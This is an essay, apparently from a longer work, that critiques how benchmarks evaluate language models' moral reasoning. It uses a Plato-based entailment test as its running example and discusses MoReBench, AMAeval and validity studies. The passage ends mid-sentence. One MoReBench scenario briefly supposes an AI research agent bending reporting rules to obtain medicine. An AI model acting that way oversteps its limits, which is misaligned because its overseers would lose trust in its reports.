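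To judge the analogy, we have to decide whether the differences between navigation and politics matter. Renford Bambrough argued in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but it isn't his job to choose which port. Much of politics is about choosing the destination. Plato would reply that philosophers know what is good, and so also know the right destination. That reply depends on his theory of Forms, the unchanging essences that philosophers are supposed to know, and McAleer considers one of the central arguments for it seriously flawed. The analogy also has an internal problem, because the ship belongs to its owner, and being good at navigation doesn't make it the navigator's.

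### What political judgement adds

Plato's case for philosopher-rulers can still provide a perfectly good entailment item:

1. Only those who know what is good for the city ought to rule it.
2. Only philosophers know what is good for the city.

The correct answer for the statement "Only philosophers ought to rule the city" is True because it follows from the premises. A convinced democrat and a devoted Platonist should both give that answer, so giving it doesn't mean endorsing rule by philosophers. Nor is it a political judgement, because both would still have to decide whether to accept the premises and what to do about the conclusion.

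The democrat might begin with premise 1, which raises the question of legitimacy, or who has the right to make decisions for everyone. David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others doesn't by itself give you authority over them. Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), held that state power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Plato wants the citizens to agree about who should rule, which he calls moderation, but McAleer distinguishes this agreement from the modern liberal idea of consent and describes Plato's view as paternalistic. Plato thinks that most people can't govern themselves well and are better off ruled by a philosopher's reason.

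Reasonable disagreement is a problem for premise 2. Rawls thought that sensible and sincere people will keep disagreeing about how to live because the evidence is complicated, they weigh it differently and they have had different experiences. Even if some people do know what is good for a city, the others may have no agreed way to recognise them. People still have to make political decisions while they disagree. The label Uncertain doesn't represent this disagreement, since it means that the premises don't settle whether a statement is true, not that reasonable people are divided about it.

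The validity of the argument from premises 1 and 2 also doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is feasible. At the end of Book VII, Socrates suggests that the quickest way to establish his city would be to send everyone over the age of ten into the countryside and bring up the children without them. Anyone deciding whether to act on the conclusion would want to know who would remove the parents, and whether a less perfect arrangement might be better than attempting this one.

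Athens had once faced a political version of Cephalus's question. In the early sixth century BC, poor Athenians used their own freedom as security for loans and could be enslaved if they didn't repay. The principle "Debts ought to be repaid" supports the creditors, while "Nobody ought to be enslaved for debt" supports the debtors. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, the two sides jointly chose Solon to settle the conflict, which gave him an authority that neither side had alone. He cancelled the debts and banned loans secured on a person's freedom, but he disappointed many of the poor by refusing to redistribute the land. Both sides resented him for the settlement. Some of his friends reportedly heard about the plan and borrowed heavily to buy land just before the debts were cancelled, which he couldn't have deduced from either principle.

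## How do models do on tests that ask for more than entailment?

Suppose Callias tells a language model about the weapon he borrowed from Simon and asks what he should do. Answering well requires several skills, and an entailment item tests only some of them.

| Skill | In the weapon case | In an entailment item? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | Simon's madness matters, the colour of his cloak doesn't | No, the writer has already chosen the premises |
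| Recognising missing information | Is anybody else in Simon's house? | Partly, since Uncertain marks a gap but the model needn't say what would fill it |
| Turning a value into a rule for the case | Caring about safety means not arming someone who may attack people | No |
| Applying the rule | Returning the weapon would arm such a person, so the rule forbids it | Yes |
| Weighing reasons | Safety matters more here than Simon's ownership | No |
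| Recommending something | Lock the weapon away and talk to Simon's family | No |

Since 2025, several groups have built tests for the other skills. These tests are hard to score because nobody can prove an answer to Callias correct the way a logician can prove a gold label. A judge, usually another language model, has to assess the answer.

### From a value to a rule

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, introduced a test called AMAeval. It measures whether a model could work as an "artificial moral assistant", which philosophers imagine as a system that helps people think through moral problems without deciding for them. The group used that literature to work out what such an assistant would have to do. It would list the possible actions and their likely consequences, and then reason in two steps:

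1. Turn an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a precept for this particular situation.
2. Decide whether the consequences of each action satisfy or violate the precept.

The assistant starts from values because Galatolo and colleagues think no precept holds in every situation. In one of their examples, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor to help him die, and the value is sanctity. In the first step, the assistant produces the precept "Uphold the sanctity of life". In the second, it concludes that helping the patient die would violate that precept.

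Galatolo and colleagues call the second step deductive, and it is more or less an entailment item with the precept as a premise. They call the first step abductive because the model has to work backwards to find a precept such that anyone who followed it here would be acting loyally or respecting sanctity. Several precepts may fit. Somebody else might think, for example, that sanctity forbids doctors to prolong a painful death. The precept about upholding life nearly settles the verdict on Lucas, so most of the moral decision happens in the first step.

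In half of the test, models grade pre-written reasoning, and their score is how often they agree with human graders. In the other half, models write the reasoning themselves, and a small language model trained on the human grades marks it. The table gives the percentages for three of the 18 models.

| Model | Grading step 1 | Grading step 2 | Writing step 1 | Writing step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
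| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2 | 66.9 | 80.4 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.2 | 89.7 |

Qwen2.5-32B came first overall. All three models did worse at deriving precepts (step 1) than at applying them (step 2). The grading columns exaggerate the difference, because step 1 had five possible grades and step 2 had only two, so guessing would score about 20 per cent on step 1 and 50 per cent on step 2. The writing columns are easier to compare, since both steps are marked acceptable or not. In those columns, 17 of the 18 models did better on step 2.

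The weak point is the small model that does the marking. Its verdicts matched the human graders' only 75 per cent of the time on each step, and judging by the published accuracies, Galatolo and colleagues probably checked it on 80 examples or fewer. It passed 98 per cent of Gemma's second steps, so its mistakes are probably mostly cases where it passed bad reasoning. If so, the scores for writing are too high. Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed models and reasoning models, so the results cover only models that few people would now choose for moral advice.

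### Rebuilding an argument

In an entailment item, the model sees a statement and judges whether it follows. Working out what follows is harder. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model wrote out the premises and conclusions, and about two thirds of the arguments passed expert review. The model being tested gets a passage and has to supply either the conclusion when given the premises (forward questions) or the premises when given the conclusion (backward questions).

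Another language model compares each answer with the reference version. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference claims that the model found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. A model could score near the bottom of that range without missing any correct conclusions, because listing extra ones lowers F1. For example, if a model lists the right conclusion along with three other plausible ones, its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/4, so its F1 is 0.4.

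Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 and found something like this. On forward questions, models often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one. Models also split "Deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims and scored zero because neither half matched the whole.

The researchers then changed the instructions and tested five mostly newer models. Telling the models how many premises to give raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on backward questions from 0.510 to 0.662 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.488 to 0.665. Adding a paragraph about what counts as an argument also helped most models. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but those scores are biased upward because the researchers picked the instructions after seeing the results. When every model got the same improved instructions, the average rose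 from 0.51 to 0.58. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a large share of the low scores came from the format and framing of the task, which seems right.

Another follow-up removed the passage from the forward questions. Scores barely fell and often rose, with GPT-5.1 going from 0.544 to 0.679 in one version. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. They may have, but the questions still included the premises, and a good reasoner could also get from those to the conclusion without the passage. Testing the models on newly written arguments would distinguish between the two explanations.

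The scores have other weaknesses. One person built the reference set, no human has taken the test, and the grading model agreed only moderately with a human grader (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect).

The reference conclusions don't always follow strictly, either. One argument has these premises:

1. False belief is bad in itself, whether or not it causes pain.
2. Deception and breaking promises cause false beliefs, or attempt to.
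3. Acts that cause things that are bad in themselves are wrong, unless something overrides this.

The reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. It leaves out the exception in premise 3, which might cover a promise broken to save a life. In an entailment benchmark, the correct label for this conclusion would be Uncertain. A model that answered "Deception is wrong unless something overrides this" would give a better-reasoned answer than the reference, but might be marked wrong.

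### Marking against a list

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 scenarios that present dilemmas rather than arguments. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system has to act by itself. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

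Fifty-three experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each list. The 23,018 criteria have weights from −3 to +3. A positive criterion describes something a good response should do, and a negative one something it should avoid. In effect, the score is

100 × (weight of the satisfied criteria) / (total weight)

ignoring minus signs, where a response satisfies a negative criterion by not doing what it describes. A list for the weapon case might contain "mentions the danger to others" (+3), "recognises that Simon owns the weapon" (+2), "suggests someone who could help" (+2) and "advises returning the weapon" (−3). A response that did the first two things and neither of the others would satisfy 8 points out of 10, for a score of 80.

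The open model GPT-oss-120b judges whether a response meets each criterion. To check its accuracy, pairs of human experts graded the same responses, producing 7,176 judgements. The AI judge's F1, averaged over "met" and "not met", was 76.3 out of 100 for the kind of response it handled worst. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77.5 at about 80 times the cost. So the judge gets a fair number of criteria wrong. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over the 500 scenarios that Chiu and colleagues used, but a consistent bias toward one style of writing wouldn't.

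The main results cover the reasoning that models write before they answer. The table gives the percentage of criteria that 14 models from 2025 satisfied.

| Quality | What the criteria ask for | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | The relevant considerations and assumptions | 52.7 | 32.1–69.1 |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 53.6 | 32.1–71.0 |
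| Logical process | How the considerations interact and trade off | 47.9 | 26.9–65.1 |
| Helpful outcome | Usable options and what they involve | 50.1 | 27.0–71.1 |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0–85.5 |

Chiu and colleagues contrast the low figure for logical process with the same models' success in mathematics and programming, but "logical" here means making reasonable trade-offs, and deduction is only a small part of that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, overlooked that young players who rely on an AI chess tutor might learn to think less for themselves and so do worse in tournaments. No entailment item would have revealed this failure, because the model missed a fact about cause and effect.

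MoReBench scores also had no clear relationship to scores on popular tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.22. But with only 14 models, even a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed.

A more serious problem with MoReBench is that a model gets credit only for what it writes down. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest, and Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models write out steps that larger ones perform without writing them down. For the closed models, the text is usually a summary of the reasoning, which can leave things out. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did so badly, since it came first out of 13 models in a later study that scored responses to the dilemmas.

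A smaller companion test, MoReBench-Theory, comes closer to entailment because it specifies which moral theory the model should use. Across 150 scenarios, models averaged 65.9 with Kantian ethics, 64.8 with utilitarianism, and only 58.0 with Aristotle's virtue ethics. Aristotle's theory provides fewer rules to apply, which may explain the lower score.

### Were the criteria too strict?

The later study, Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), argues that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. The experts listed everything a good answer might mention, but the models wrote ordinary answers, which never mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the experts' task, having each one write its own list of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. MoReBench's judge then checked how much of the experts' list each model's list covered.

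| Model | Coverage by the model's own list (%) | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |

The bottom two rows are surprising because Mistral 7B, a tiny model from 2023, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Alternatively, the task may be too easy, because a general criterion like "considers everyone affected" would match something on almost any expert's list. One way to test this would be to compare a model's list for one dilemma with the experts' list for a different one. If the coverage stayed high, the models would be getting credit for generalities.

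Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the experts made. Most of the models' surplus concerns practical wisdom, framing or intellectual humility, including advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion and to separate facts from assumptions. If we count only points about consequences, duties and roles, the totals are nearly equal, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers wouldn't count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

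Their most striking result is that models scored much higher when the experts' criteria were made more general. MoReBench's own instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged many of the criteria as too specific and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The rewriting changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

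So scores depend heavily on how the criteria are worded, and a MoReBench score of 70 doesn't show that a model missed 30 per cent of what matters. It's less clear that 89 is the right figure, because general criteria are easier to meet and language models did the rewriting. On the rewritten criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised test barely distinguishes them. Small models may really be that good, but a test on which almost every model scores close to full marks can't show this.

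Chiu and colleagues had experts write good answers to 30 of the scenarios to check the criteria, although Zhu and Lazar say that there is no human comparison for the task of analysing a dilemma. The experts' answers averaged 0.53 for one side of the dilemma and 0.55 for the other. It isn't clear how these compare with the models' scores, because Chiu and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the scale. Its description implies a scale from 0 to 1, which would mean that the experts did worse than most models. Its printed formula implies a scale from −1 to 1, which would make 0.53 equivalent to about 77 out of 100 and put the experts above all 13 models on the original criteria.

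Zhu and Lazar also note that their method can't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its own weighing of the considerations. They point out that this would take a formal check of validity, which nobody has yet added to tests of this kind. Entailment items are best at testing this part of moral reasoning, whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it.

### Mature language about every dilemma

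Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are much less impressed with models' moral reasoning. They used a theory by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who divided moral reasoning into six stages. People at stage 1 want to avoid punishment, those at stage 4 think about law and social order, and those at stage 6 appeal to universal principles. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife will die without a drug that he can't afford, and people are asked whether he should steal it. Kohlberg cared about the reasons they gave, not whether they answered yes or no.

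Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models the Heinz dilemma and five others, including the trolley problem and a broken promise. A language model assigned each of the more than 600 responses to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the responses. Among people, the figure is about 20 per cent, and half reason at stage 4. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas (5.28 to 5.61), and asking the models to think step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound morally mature without the reasoning that such language normally reflects.

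The 86 per cent figure isn't enough to show this, since a model that was very good at moral reasoning would presumably also give principled reasons most of the time. Kasat and colleagues rely more on the lack of variation. But a stage describes the type of reason and little of its content. One answer could defend Heinz by appealing to the right to life, and another could condemn a broken promise because promises depend on trust. Both might count as stage 5, although they have little else in common.

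The researchers also report a very high consistency statistic, above 0.90, and conclude that models' responses to different dilemmas are "logically indistinguishable". A high value means roughly that models which score higher than others on one of the six dilemmas also score higher on the rest. This could happen even if every model adapted its arguments to each case.

Kasat and colleagues also found that some models, mostly medium-sized ones such as Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for what the researchers classify as lower-stage choices. This would be more damaging than their other main finding if the choices really conflicted with the stated reasons, because something would then be wrong with the models' reasoning. But on Kohlberg's theory, "Heinz should steal the drug" doesn't belong to any stage until we know the reason for it, so the mismatch may come from assigning stages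 to choices.

Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could be circular, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble what companies train models to express. The models that did the scoring had similar training, and no humans checked the scores.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found more movement within individual answers. Three models reasoned about 1,200 scenarios in four steps each, and a scoring model divided 100 points per step among five moral theories. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against a fixed way of talking, since the leading theory often got only about 35 points and a small shift could put another one ahead. In a separate experiment, making models stick to a single theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. An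 entailment item about justice similarly restricts a model to one theory when all its premises come from that theory.

### How far do the two sides disagree?

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* measure different things, so their results could easily both be right even though they seem to conflict. Kasat and colleagues classify the type of reason a model gives, while Zhu and Lazar count how many relevant considerations it can list. A model that mentioned autonomy, harm, trust and rights in response to every dilemma would look as if it were only imitating moral reasoning in the first study, but would probably do well in the second.

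The underlying disagreement is about whether models' reasons change with the details of a case. Neither study tests this directly, which would require pairs of cases that look alike but differ in one detail that matters. The reworded scenarios from psychology are a test of this kind, though they were run on old models. In that test, GPT-4o-mini's response did not change when someone paid debts before feeding their children.

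Tests like that are part of what Google DeepMind researchers and their co-authors propose in a paper in *Nature*. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, want evaluations to show that a model produces appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. They identify three obstacles:

- **The facsimile problem.** A model may imitate reasoning without understanding it.
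- **Moral multidimensionality.** A decision can depend on many considerations at once, moral and non-moral, and their importance changes with the context.
- **Moral pluralism.** People around the world who use the same model have different moral views.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial evaluations with confirmatory ones. Roughly, adversarial evaluations are meant to catch a model imitating, and confirmatory ones are meant to find positive evidence of competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), where one of the co-authors works, they think such competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well when very many people use it.

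The facsimile problem applies to both studies. Kasat and colleagues think their evidence shows models imitating moral reasoning, but it also fits a model that reasons well. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right kind of reasons. So the two teams disagree less about the evidence than about which explanation to assume until someone runs a better test.

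In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model by having it argue about dilemmas and then judge its own arguments against each other. They worried that the model would learn to propose easy compromises, so they used a logic solver to confirm that the duties in each dilemma, once formalised, couldn't all be met. The training made the model more consistent but didn't improve its moral judgement on other benchmarks. This supports the worry behind "moral ventriloquism", at least for models trained on their own judgements.

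*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) has a model give a verdict on one of 200 ambiguous dilemmas and then defend it against critical questions, which depend on the type of argument it used. The model is scored on its defence, not its verdict. That should make the test harder to pass on eloquence alone, although a fluent model might still invent a good defence for a verdict it reached in some other way.

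In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar says he thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. But he separates recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has worked mostly on the former. None of the tests in this section requires models to take much action, even when the dilemma is about an AI agent.

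### Finding the relevant features

Lazar also co-wrote one of the strongest criticisms of these tests, *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), which surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all of them used what the survey calls moral packaging, in which somebody has already reduced the situation to a short description of what matters. *Beyond Verdicts* compares this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. By its count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

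The criticism also applies to MoReBench, whose scenarios average 195 words. It applies even more to entailment items such as RepublicQA's version of the weapon case, which already states the danger as a premise.

Snoswell and colleagues also object to scoring models against right answers. In 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed, researchers compared models' judgements with some reference standard, although reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would prefer to test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Their objection largely doesn't apply to entailment benchmarks, but only because these leave out the judgements that people disagree about.

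Kilov and colleagues tried to measure the effect of packaging. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 short moral stories from earlier research. Another 590 people, who were not shown any right answers, then judged which of two responses was better on each of five skills. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any skill. GPT-4o had its largest lead in identifying the relevant features, where the judges would prefer its response to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. The human responses were the best of four to six for each story, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical participant gave.

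For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories that left out morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding the features that mattered.

This is good evidence that packaged cases overstate models' ability, but the experiment used only 12 stories, and the judges may have been rewarding clear writing as well as moral insight. The models were also from early 2025 or before. Newer ones are much better at picking relevant facts out of long documents, so the gap may have closed. Zhu and Lazar, who used newer models, still warn that a model could be good at listing criteria but fail when it has to identify what matters on its own.

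## What could a score show about a model's ethical competence?

Suppose a new model gets 95 per cent of RepublicQA right. People could draw at least four conclusions from this, each stronger than the last:

1. The model deduces correctly when the premises contain words like "just" and "good".
2. It understands the texts that the items come from.
3. It reasons well about moral questions.
4. It will act well when someone puts it to work.

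The claim about deduction is closest to what the model did, but it still needs evidence that the labels are correct and that the model used the premises rather than its own beliefs or its memory of Plato.

To test whether the model understands the texts, we should give it an unfamiliar passage and ask what the speaker claims, what he has taken back and what he assumes without saying so. RepublicQA's annotators did this interpretation themselves when they wrote the premises.

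Supporting the claim about moral reasoning requires cases in which nobody has already picked out the relevant facts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of various situations, with and without irrelevant details added. The details changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on what those features were. This stability is encouraging, but a model that listed the same general considerations for every situation would show it too.

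The claim that a model acts well needs evidence of what the model does. People can easily confuse it with the claim that a model reasons well, because they use "moral competence" for both. Kilov and colleagues define the term as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but they scored written answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it.

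### What would a low score show?

A low score could mean that the model deduces badly, misunderstands the texts, reasons badly about morality or will act badly. But it could also result from wrong labels or the answer format, which should be ruled out first. For example, the instructions for bAbI, an older benchmark, call for a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items in one sample ask for a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

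That example comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a case of refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and the scoring rule counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how much it knows. On a moral entailment benchmark, a model might similarly refuse to reason from "Whatever makes a city richer is just", and it would lose the point even though it was right to object to the premise.

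If we can rule out these explanations, a low score is good evidence that the model deduces badly with moral vocabulary. It is also some evidence of poor moral reasoning, since a model that can't work out what its principles imply can't test them that way. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the texts, because a reader who knew Plato well might lose points by supplying premises that Plato took for granted. It is hardly any evidence about conduct, since the people in the belief bias experiments were presumably mostly decent, yet they accepted most of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions.

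### Content, convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have faced the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and they look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. RepublicQA has low content validity as a test of moral competence, because it tests whether a model can apply a rule but not whether it can notice what matters, weigh reasons or decide what to do. Adding thousands of items in the same format wouldn't improve this coverage.

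A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different traits. If RepublicQA measures moral reasoning, it should rank models in much the same order as *MoReBench*, another test of moral reasoning, and agree less with FOLIO, a logic test. If its ranking is closer to FOLIO's, it probably measures logical reasoning applied to moral language.

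The published scores are too few to settle whether RepublicQA measures ethical competence. Only four models have a RepublicQA score for direct answers, and two of those are tied. Even without ties, two unrelated tests would rank four models in the same order by chance one time in 24.

### How often do benchmark makers check?

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini and then 29 expert reviewers removed the papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each one.

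Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4 per cent) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what they intended, and 35.2 per cent compared it with similar benchmarks. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). The standard for evidence was also generous, since evidence could include the authors' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better.

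The definition of moral reasoning is highly contested. Bean and colleagues recommend at least specifying what a benchmark leaves out and separately testing any other skills its items require. For RepublicQA, that would mean measuring how well models read difficult prose and how much they already know about Plato.

### Do ethics benchmarks measure ethics?

Desai and colleagues checked convergent and discriminant validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or ethics. They dropped four on which the best models barely beat the typical one and four with formatting problems. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

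Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the two kinds don't seem to measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often correlated only weakly. The ethics benchmarks correlated more with tests of general capability than with each other.

The researchers also tried to predict whether a model would get a particular item right, once using a single ability score for both benchmarks in a pair and once using a separate score for each. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should predict better. The table gives the average improvement from using separate scores, on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

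| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
| One ethics and one capability benchmark | 0.012 |
| One test of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless ones | 0.062 |

Separating ethics from capability helped no more than separating two capability tests from each other. This fits the view that a high score on an ethics benchmark mostly reflects general capability.

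But Desai and colleagues used only two ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralChoice, so the agreement between them is a single number. The part of MoralChoice they used consists of ambiguous dilemmas with no agreed right answer, so it isn't clear what a high rank on it means. Better models also tend to do better at everything, so scores on tests of different skills can correlate, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability, though they suggest a way to do it.

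Their result about format matters more for RepublicQA. A shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as a shared subject did (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all the others, a shared subject no longer predicted closer agreement.

RepublicQA and FOLIO both score answers against fixed labels, while *MoReBench* uses a language model to score them. We should therefore expect RepublicQA's ranking of models to look more like FOLIO's even if RepublicQA does measure moral reasoning. A fair comparison would test both logic and moral reasoning in both formats. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced this approach of measuring every quality by every method for the same reason.

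BBQ, one of the individual benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined, resembles an entailment test. It is supposed to measure social bias, with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, much like Uncertain. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reasons carelessly. BBQ's accuracy scores agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. The data are public, so anyone who ran RepublicQA on some of the same models could make the same comparison for it.

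### A test with controls

Correlations need many models. We can learn more about a single model by changing the items and seeing whether its answers change when they should. Take a short version of the weapon case:

- Returning Simon's weapon would enable harm to innocent people.
- No action that enables harm to innocent people is just.

The statement is "Returning Simon's weapon is just", and the label is False. From this item we can make three more.

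| Version | Second premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No action that enables harm to innocent people is just. | False |
| Invented word | No action that enables harm to innocent people is dask. | False |
| Premise removed | (none) | Uncertain |
| Premise reversed | Every action that enables harm to innocent people is just. | True |

In the version with the invented word, the statement becomes "Returning Simon's weapon is dask". A model that answers by deduction should find this as easy as the original. If an item uses both "just" and "unjust", the invented words should be unrelated, because "dask" and "undask" would reveal that they are opposites. The item writer would also have to state that nothing is both, since readers can't know this about words they have never seen.

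When we remove a premise, we have to make sure that the remaining premises don't still entail the answer. Reversing a premise here makes it repugnant, so a wrong answer could come from poor deduction or from an objection to the premise. Some families of items should therefore start with a repugnant premise that becomes decent when reversed. It would also help to add the question "If these premises were true, would the statement have to be true?" to RepublicQA's "Is the statement correct?"

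Next, two specialists in ancient philosophy would each reconstruct the argument in the same passage without seeing the other's version. Plato's argument that just people are happier would suit this test, because its conclusion is labelled True if the specialist uses one predicate for justice and Uncertain if they use two. If their versions differed this way, a model that follows the premises would change its answer between them, while a model that had learned one standard interpretation would probably give the same answer twice.

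Finally, two logicians would independently translate each item into formal logic, and a solver would check every label. Failing to find a proof wouldn't be enough to confirm an Uncertain label, since the solver may have run out of time. A second kind of program, called a model finder, would have to produce two situations in which the premises hold, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. If the two translations led to different labels, the English would need rewriting.

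A model would get credit for a family only if it answered all four versions correctly. Guessing would succeed one time in 81. A model that relied only on the judgment that arming a madman is unjust would get the original right but fail the family when the premise was removed or reversed.

### What each conclusion predicts

These controls can separate deduction from belief and memory, but the stronger claims need other tests as well. The table shows the rough pattern we should expect under each explanation of a high score. The percentages are invented, and a dash means there is no clear prediction.

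| Test | Uses belief or memory | Only deduces | Understands the texts | Reasons well morally | Acts well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Invented words | 40 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Premise removed | 20 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Premise reversed | 10 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Reconstructing unfamiliar passages | 40 | 40 | 85 | – | – |
| Finding what matters in raw cases | 40 | 40 | 40 | 85 | 85 |
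| Avoiding harm during long tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 95 |

The first four rows are the same in every column except the one for belief and memory. So even if a model passed every control perfectly, we would have no reason to prefer "reasons well morally" or "acts well" to "only deduces". Only the last three rows, none of which is an entailment test, can give us such a reason.

A model that did well on everything except the items with a missing premise would probably be filling the gaps with its own assumptions. One that failed only when a premise was repugnant, but answered correctly when asked what would follow if the premise were true, would be objecting to the premise rather than reasoning badly. If a model did poorly on the published RepublicQA but well on the solver-checked items, the most likely cause would be errors in the published labels. With 200 items in each row, a gap of more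 than about ten points between rows would be unlikely to come from chance.

### Finding beliefs that conflict

The entailment format is well suited to one moral use, checking whether a model's answers to moral questions are consistent. We can ask the model whether it accepts an argument's premises instead of telling it to take them as given. If it accepts the premises of a valid argument but rejects the conclusion, its answers are inconsistent, and we can show this without deciding the moral question.

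An argument based on one that Peter Singer published in 1972 would be a good candidate, since many people like its premises better than its conclusion:

1. If an action would prevent something very bad and cost us nothing nearly as important, we ought to do it.
2. Giving away the money we spend on luxuries would prevent something very bad and cost us nothing nearly as important.
3. So we ought to give away the money we spend on luxuries.

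We would put the three sentences to the model in separate conversations, so that it couldn't simply adjust one answer to fit another. We should also ask how confident it is in each. A person can reasonably accept several premises and doubt what follows from them, because small doubts add up. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so if the premises have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability c of the conclusion must satisfy

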